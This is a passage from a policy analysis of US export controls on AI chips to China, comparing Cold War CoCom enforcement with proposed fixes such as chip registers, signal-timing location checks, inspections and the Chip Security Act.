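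Congress may now limit the president's power to allow chip sales to China. One measure planned for the defence bill would ban sales of Nvidia's stronger Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

The case for trading chips for minerals is that American manufacturers cannot quickly replace some Chinese minerals. A long shortage of them might do more harm than selling China some older chips. Chips also go out of date, so a control that is valuable in a negotiation today may be worth little in three years.

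However, the United States cannot take back chips it has delivered if China cuts off minerals again next year. Such a deal also encourages China to restrict minerals whenever it wants a control lifted. Judging the 2025 deal would require knowing how much of the mineral supply China would have restored anyway and what Chinese companies did with the extra chips.

Bargaining also makes it harder to ask allies for sacrifices. Washington now lets Nvidia sell finished chips to China, but some in Congress want ASML to stop servicing older chipmaking machines there. One security argument for treating chips and machines differently is that a lithography machine can print chips for years after an Nvidia H200 is obsolete. But the Dutch company would still be giving up revenue while the American one gains sales.

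### Does the United States still need its allies' consent?

The United States can do more without its allies' consent than it could under CoCom, at least for the most advanced tools. Soviet buyers could often find another supplier in Western Europe or Japan, but ASML has no rival for its most advanced machines, and it makes light sources for them in California. In the 1982 pipeline dispute, European governments could order firms to deliver compressors. The Dutch government might give ASML a similar order, but ASML would have trouble building its next machines without American parts.

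The United States has still tried to get other countries' consent. It negotiated for about five months before the Netherlands and Japan announced their 2023 controls, and it exempted both from its December 2024 rule. It did not exempt South Korea, but left open the possibility of doing so if South Korea adopted equivalent controls.

The United States seeks its allies' agreement on controls partly because allied officials can inspect and prosecute local companies, while American investigators abroad usually need the local government's permission. A quarrel over chipmaking tools could also damage alliances that the United States needs for other purposes. *Hard Then, Harder Now* argues that rivalry with China matters more to American security than to that of its allies, while the allies have more to lose economically. This disagreement remains even when a machine has only one supplier.

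American power over suppliers is least useful once chips reach a trader or data centre. The United States can stop Nvidia from selling to a Malaysian company, but it needs Malaysia's help to find out whether a server is still in its rack. Pressure on the five countries in the November rule may also push the trade into other countries. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that after Megaspeed failed checks, an executive suggested ordering servers through a Japanese company.

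The MATCH Act could provide a clearer test of whether American law can replace allied consent. Suppose Congress passes it and the Netherlands does not align its controls with American ones within 150 days. If ASML then stopped servicing machines that Dutch law still allowed it to service, the United States would have stopped the servicing without Dutch consent. The Dutch government could then order ASML to continue, as European governments ordered their firms to do in 1982.

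ASML could also try to remove American parts from its machines, but that would be harder than it was for satellite makers. Under the December 2024 definition, even a Dutch-designed chip can count as American if the factory that made it used American equipment.

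## Which repairs would close which gap?

Most proposed repairs would make smuggling riskier for firms. Fewer would limit what governments choose to license or what their exceptions let through. Japan and Norway tried to raise the risks for firms after the Toshiba scandal, and Japanese exporters became much more cautious, though nobody has shown how many forbidden sales this stopped. Congress is now close to requiring checks on where exported AI chips end up, which would help against smuggling chips but not against renting them.

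### After the Toshiba scandal

In September 1987 Japan raised the maximum prison sentence for illegal exports from three years to five, according to State Department papers that the Office of Management and Budget circulated. The time limit for prosecutions rose with it to five years. Under that limit, prosecutors could have charged Toshiba Machine with exporting the nine-axis machines as well as the parts it supplied later. Administrative penalties, such as the trade ban on the company, could now last three years instead of one.

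Japan's trade ministry, MITI, also increased its staff checking licence applications from 40 to 62 in 1987 and planned to reach 103 in 1988, with five times the budget, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan curbs sale of illegal technology to Soviet bloc*. Exporters had to submit their original contracts and set up internal compliance programmes.

Norway announced a bill that would extend its time limit from two years to ten and make accomplices and negligent firms liable. Officials also recommended four more licensing officers and five to ten export control specialists for the customs service.

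In January 1988 CoCom's members agreed to tighten enforcement and shorten their list of controlled goods. They had already lifted controls on some slower personal computers that were widely available by then, the Associated Press reported. A shorter list helps enforcement because inspectors spend less time on harmless goods and governments need fewer exceptions.

Japan's exports to the Soviet Union fell by about 20%, with hardly any machinery exports in the second half of 1987. This is the best evidence that the Japanese reforms had an effect, but it is weak evidence that forbidden sales fell. The total included uncontrolled goods, Toshiba Machine was under a trade ban, and the new checks had delayed licences by several months. An official of Japan's association for trade with the Soviet bloc said many manufacturers "got scared" and saw no reason to take a risk when business was good at home.

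MITI, whose main job was to promote trade, also stayed in charge. It decided which cases to show the Foreign Ministry, and American officials doubted its new strictness would last. CoCom closed six years later. A better test of the reforms would have been to open a random sample of crates before and after them and count the machines that did not match their papers.

### More staff and rewards for informers

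BIS has a small budget and old computer systems. The Trump administration has asked Congress to give the agency $450 million for fiscal year 2027. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) doubt that even this would be enough, so they favour checks that companies or outside auditors can carry out.

More investigators would raise the chance of catching a smuggler, and they could work on any kind of leak. But they usually need local permission to inspect a warehouse abroad, and they have to know which one to visit.

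Insiders often know about illegal exports. In May 2026 the Senate unanimously passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would create a programme at BIS to reward people who report them, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026). By one account, the Toshiba sale came to light because a middleman demanded money for his silence and nobody paid him. A lawful reward would give such a person more reason to report, making each accomplice a greater risk to the others. BIS would have to spend time sorting good tips from malicious ones.

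### Liability for sellers

Under current law, Nvidia and the server makers are liable for a resale only if they knew, or deliberately avoided knowing, that the reseller meant to divert the chips. Foreign resellers are liable too, though American prosecutors can't always reach them.

A stricter rule could make the first seller pay for missing chips regardless of what it knew. Suppose a distributor sells 1,000 H100s for $31 million and must pay the price of any chip it cannot account for a year later. If 5% disappear, it owes $1.55 million, which is its whole profit at an assumed margin of 5%. It would have good reason to investigate its customers before selling.

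Some of the burden would fall on honest firms deceived by their customers. Sellers would prefer large, familiar buyers, and a small Malaysian company might find nobody willing to supply it. The rule would also be useless without a way to count the chips.

### A register of chips

BIS knows how many chips exporters have declared, but not how many are in each data centre. A register would list every chip's serial number, owner and location. Owners would report each sale or move, and officials in a host country such as Malaysia could learn which companies held the chips.

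Some data centres that can import chips without separate licences already keep inventories and report to BIS twice a year, so extending that duty to others should be feasible. Resales between foreign companies are harder to track, since a register would miss them unless the host country made the companies report them, and owners can also lie in their reports.

Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS test the register by picking serial numbers at random and giving each owner 24 to 48 hours to send the chip to a nearby American embassy or consulate. Data centres already replace failed chips, at a rate of about 0.45% a year in one group of 1,056.

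The number of random requests needed to detect missing chips depends on the share that are missing. If a tenth of a company's chips are missing, 30 requests have a 96% chance of including at least one missing chip, since 0.9³⁰ is about 4%. If only 1% are missing, 30 requests have a 26% chance, and it takes about 300 to reach 95%.

A smuggler could also fly a single card back from southern China to Singapore within the deadline, though doing this with dozens of chips at once would be much harder. Embassies would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a swapped serial number, so Avellar and Grunewald propose starting in a few countries, such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

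### Timing a signal

A chip can also help to prove where it is. A "landmark" server at a known place sends it a random message, the chip signs the message with a secret key that no other chip has, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, or 200 km per millisecond. Half of the round trip is the outward journey, so the chip's greatest possible distance is:

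distance = ½ × round-trip time × signal speed

In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) tested the principle on a rented B200. Their nearest measuring point got a reply in 0.79 milliseconds, which put the chip within 79 km of that point. Combining 168 points, they placed the chip within 44 km of the provider's stated data centre and ruled out all 11 false locations they tried. They could place an older chip, which had fewer measuring points nearby, only to within 270 km.

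Suppose a company says its chips are in Johor, Malaysia, and the landmark is across the strait in Singapore. The island of Hainan, in southern China, is about 2,000 km away.

| Round trip | Greatest distance by fibre | Greatest distance at the full speed of light | What the reply proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 milliseconds | 200 km | 300 km | The chip is not in China |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,000 km | 1,500 km | The chip is not in China |
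| 20 milliseconds | 2,000 km | 3,000 km | Nothing, since the chip could be in Johor or Hainan |

Someone cheating can delay a chip's reply but can't make the signal travel faster than light, so a quick reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby. A slow reply may only mean that the network is busy. The rule has to require a quick reply and treat repeated failure to give one as a reason to inspect.

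The secret key matters as much as the timing because, without it, a decoy in Singapore could answer for a chip in Hainan. But a smuggler who extracted the key or took control of the landmark could still deceive the system. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) recommends stronger physical protection for the key, which would require changing the hardware.

The estimated cost is low: under $1 million to write the software and $2.5–12.5 million a year to run the landmarks. The upper annual figure is about the price of 400 H100s. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that it could work in two to four years, but Avellar and Grunewald now think about one year is enough.

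Timing checks can locate chips only when they are running and connected to a network, not while they are in a crate or a warehouse. The servers in the Super Micro case allegedly went on to China in unmarked boxes, so they might never have sent a response from Southeast Asia. If a register required each chip to report from its declared location within, say, 60 days of delivery, officials could treat a missing report as a warning.

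Timing also cannot identify the customer. The chips in Johor reply in two milliseconds whether a Malaysian hospital or a company in Shanghai is using them over the network, so even perfect location checks would not stop remote rentals.

### Inspections

An inspector can see whether a data centre exists, how many servers it holds and whether they work. After the Super Micro case, which involved replica servers, Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to look for signs of tampering with labels, test the machines and check the identity of the people showing them round. The strongest test is to switch on a random sample of chips and have each one sign a message with its secret key.

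Visits take a lot of staff time, and they work best without much warning. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill asks only for "periodic" inspections, which would let a company prepare. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the point is sound.

Inspection by video is cheaper. An employee carries a camera through the building while an auditor gives unexpected instructions, such as to open a particular rack or hold up a code. AI can now generate convincing live video, so auditors would also need secure cameras and other evidence.

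Inspectors also can inspect only the sites they know about. In the late 1980s, the International Atomic Energy Agency concentrated on declared nuclear sites and missed Iraq's secret weapons programme. A chip inspectorate that visited only registered data centres could miss secret ones in the same way. This matters most for an inclusive agreement, in which rivals limit their own technology and inspect each other, because a country's undeclared clusters would be the main danger.

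### Checks by cloud providers

Cloud companies are better placed than inspectors to notice rentals, because they bill the customer and allocate the chips. Before selling or renting, a company can search corporate records for the customer's real owners and compare the order with the customer's business. That comparison should have stopped the Tampa property company from buying A100s and raised questions about Megaspeed's sudden spending.

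Avellar and Grunewald rate the ownership search as moderately effective and the comparison with the customer's business as weak on its own. They also suggest auditing how much computing capacity each provider allocates to each customer. An auditor could compare the provider's records with its declarations, which would help enforce the American limit on unlicensed rentals.

None of these checks will catch a respectable tenant that secretly sublets its chips. They will also miss a customer that splits an order among several providers, unless the providers pool their data, most of which would concern lawful customers.

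### Rules that bind governments

The repairs so far mainly make evasion harder for companies. The "no undercut" rule suggested for Wassenaar would limit governments, because members would have to honour each other's recent refusals. It would cost little money, but ministers would give up some control over their own trade, and members would have to tell each other promptly which buyers they had refused and who owned those buyers.

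The rule would matter most for chipmaking tools, since Dutch and Japanese firms make machines that American law may not fully cover. It would matter less for Nvidia's chips, because American re-export controls already apply to them abroad. For rentals of computing power, the rule could still stop a customer refused a licence in Washington from getting one in Japan. It would have to apply to the buyer's owners too, because a refused company can order again under another name.

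Regularly revising thresholds addresses carve-outs. If the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling at the rate Scher and colleagues cite, the American rental limit of 760 H100s would have to drop to about 250 after one year and 84 after two to keep the same ability out of reach. An inclusive agreement that forbids a dangerous level of ability needs these reductions. A supplier regime meant only to preserve its lead could sometimes raise its limits, provided its own companies' compute grew faster.

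Fixed review dates would also shorten the time companies have to sell a chip designed to fall just under a limit. Nvidia had about a year for the A800 and H800, and six-monthly reviews might have halved that. But governments can be slow to complete a review. A rule that tightened the limit automatically, unless every member agreed otherwise, would prevent a single member from blocking the change. Companies could lose money under such a rule, because a chip takes years to design and might become unsaleable before it is finished. And updating the limit would not help if officials had chosen a poor measure, as they did with connection speed in 2022.

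### The Chip Security Act

The American bill closest to becoming law is the Chip Security Act, which Representative Bill Huizenga introduced in May 2025. Reports differ on how far it has progressed. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. In July, a news report reproduced in *Tech* (Office of Sen. Banks, 2026) said the bill would go into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, though much was still changing.

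Reports of the Senate Banking Committee chairman's endorsement on 3 December also differ. Political Wire called it significant, while Faisal reported that the chairman's was the last approval needed and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed. On either account, Congress still had to pass the final defence bill and the president had to sign it before the act could become law.

The clearest guide to its contents is Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, a version he offered in June for the House defence bill. It would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported AI chips, and the final text may differ. The department could choose among several mechanisms:

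- On-site audits or inventories.
- Regular statements by an American or other trusted company that all its chips are accounted for.
- Location checks by signal timing.
- Other methods that give good evidence against diversion.

Under the bill, the department could keep a register of chips and their users. But the bill is weaker than the phrase "location tracking" suggests, because the department could rely on companies' statements, much as CoCom relied on buyers' promises. The bill would also create a new carve-out by letting the department waive the requirements, after giving Congress 30 days' notice, if they put too great a burden on American competitiveness.

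In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office estimates that the committee's version of the bill would require the equivalent of ten extra staff at BIS and cost $12 million from 2026 to 2031. The office expects very few additional people or companies to face penalties.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's own representatives had said to him, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

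Nvidia's later actions support Foster. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reported that Nvidia said on 30 November it would require "neoclouds", newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to use its Fleet Intelligence software if they are outside the United States. The software locates chips using signal delays and data from the servers, and already covers more than 100,000 of them, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). This largely answers the claim that tracking is infeasible, but it is less clear how well the software works against a determined smuggler. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) noted that Nvidia had given no start date, and cited an estimate that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles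 at best. At that accuracy, they could show whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not whether it is in a data centre or a nearby warehouse.

Nvidia has also argued that kill switches and hidden access would make its chips less secure. Huizenga's June text does not direct the department to require a kill switch, a block on use outside certain areas, or any hardware change for location checks. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, says signal timing protects privacy. A timing check gives only a rough position and reveals nothing about the customer's work. Foreign buyers may still distrust software that lets an American company check on their machines, and Fleet Intelligence collects more than timing data.

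On competitiveness, supporters argue that tracking would let BIS approve more exports, because it would no longer have to choose between broad bans and widespread smuggling. But if BIS doesn't use the information to approve more sales, foreign buyers will have accepted tracking without getting more access in return.

### Repairs and gaps

The table marks which gap each repair would narrow, assuming that governments enforce it.

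| Repair | Firm incentives | National discretion | Licensing carve-outs | Does it need host countries' consent? | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More staff and rewards for informers | Yes | No | No | Only for work abroad | Both designs |
| Liability for sellers | Yes | No | No | Not for domestic sellers; usually for foreign ones | Both designs |
| Register of chips | Partly | Partly, if members share it | Partly, by exposing misuse | Yes, to cover local resales | Both designs |
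| Location checks by signal timing | Yes, against diversion | Partly, since evidence doesn't depend on local officials | No | Not for the signal; yes to investigate a failure | Both, but rivals must trust the keys and landmarks |
| Physical inspection | Yes | Partly, if foreign inspectors take part | Partly, by checking conditions | Yes | Both; essential to an inclusive agreement |
| Checks by cloud providers | Partly | No | Partly, by finding split or hidden rentals | Usually, for providers based there | Both designs |
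| Rule against undercutting | Partly, since rivals cannot take a refused sale | Yes | No | Yes, if the host licenses exports or rentals | Supplier regime |
| Thresholds revised on schedule | No | Partly, if changes are automatic | Yes | Only if the host must change its own law | Both, though the limits may move in opposite directions |
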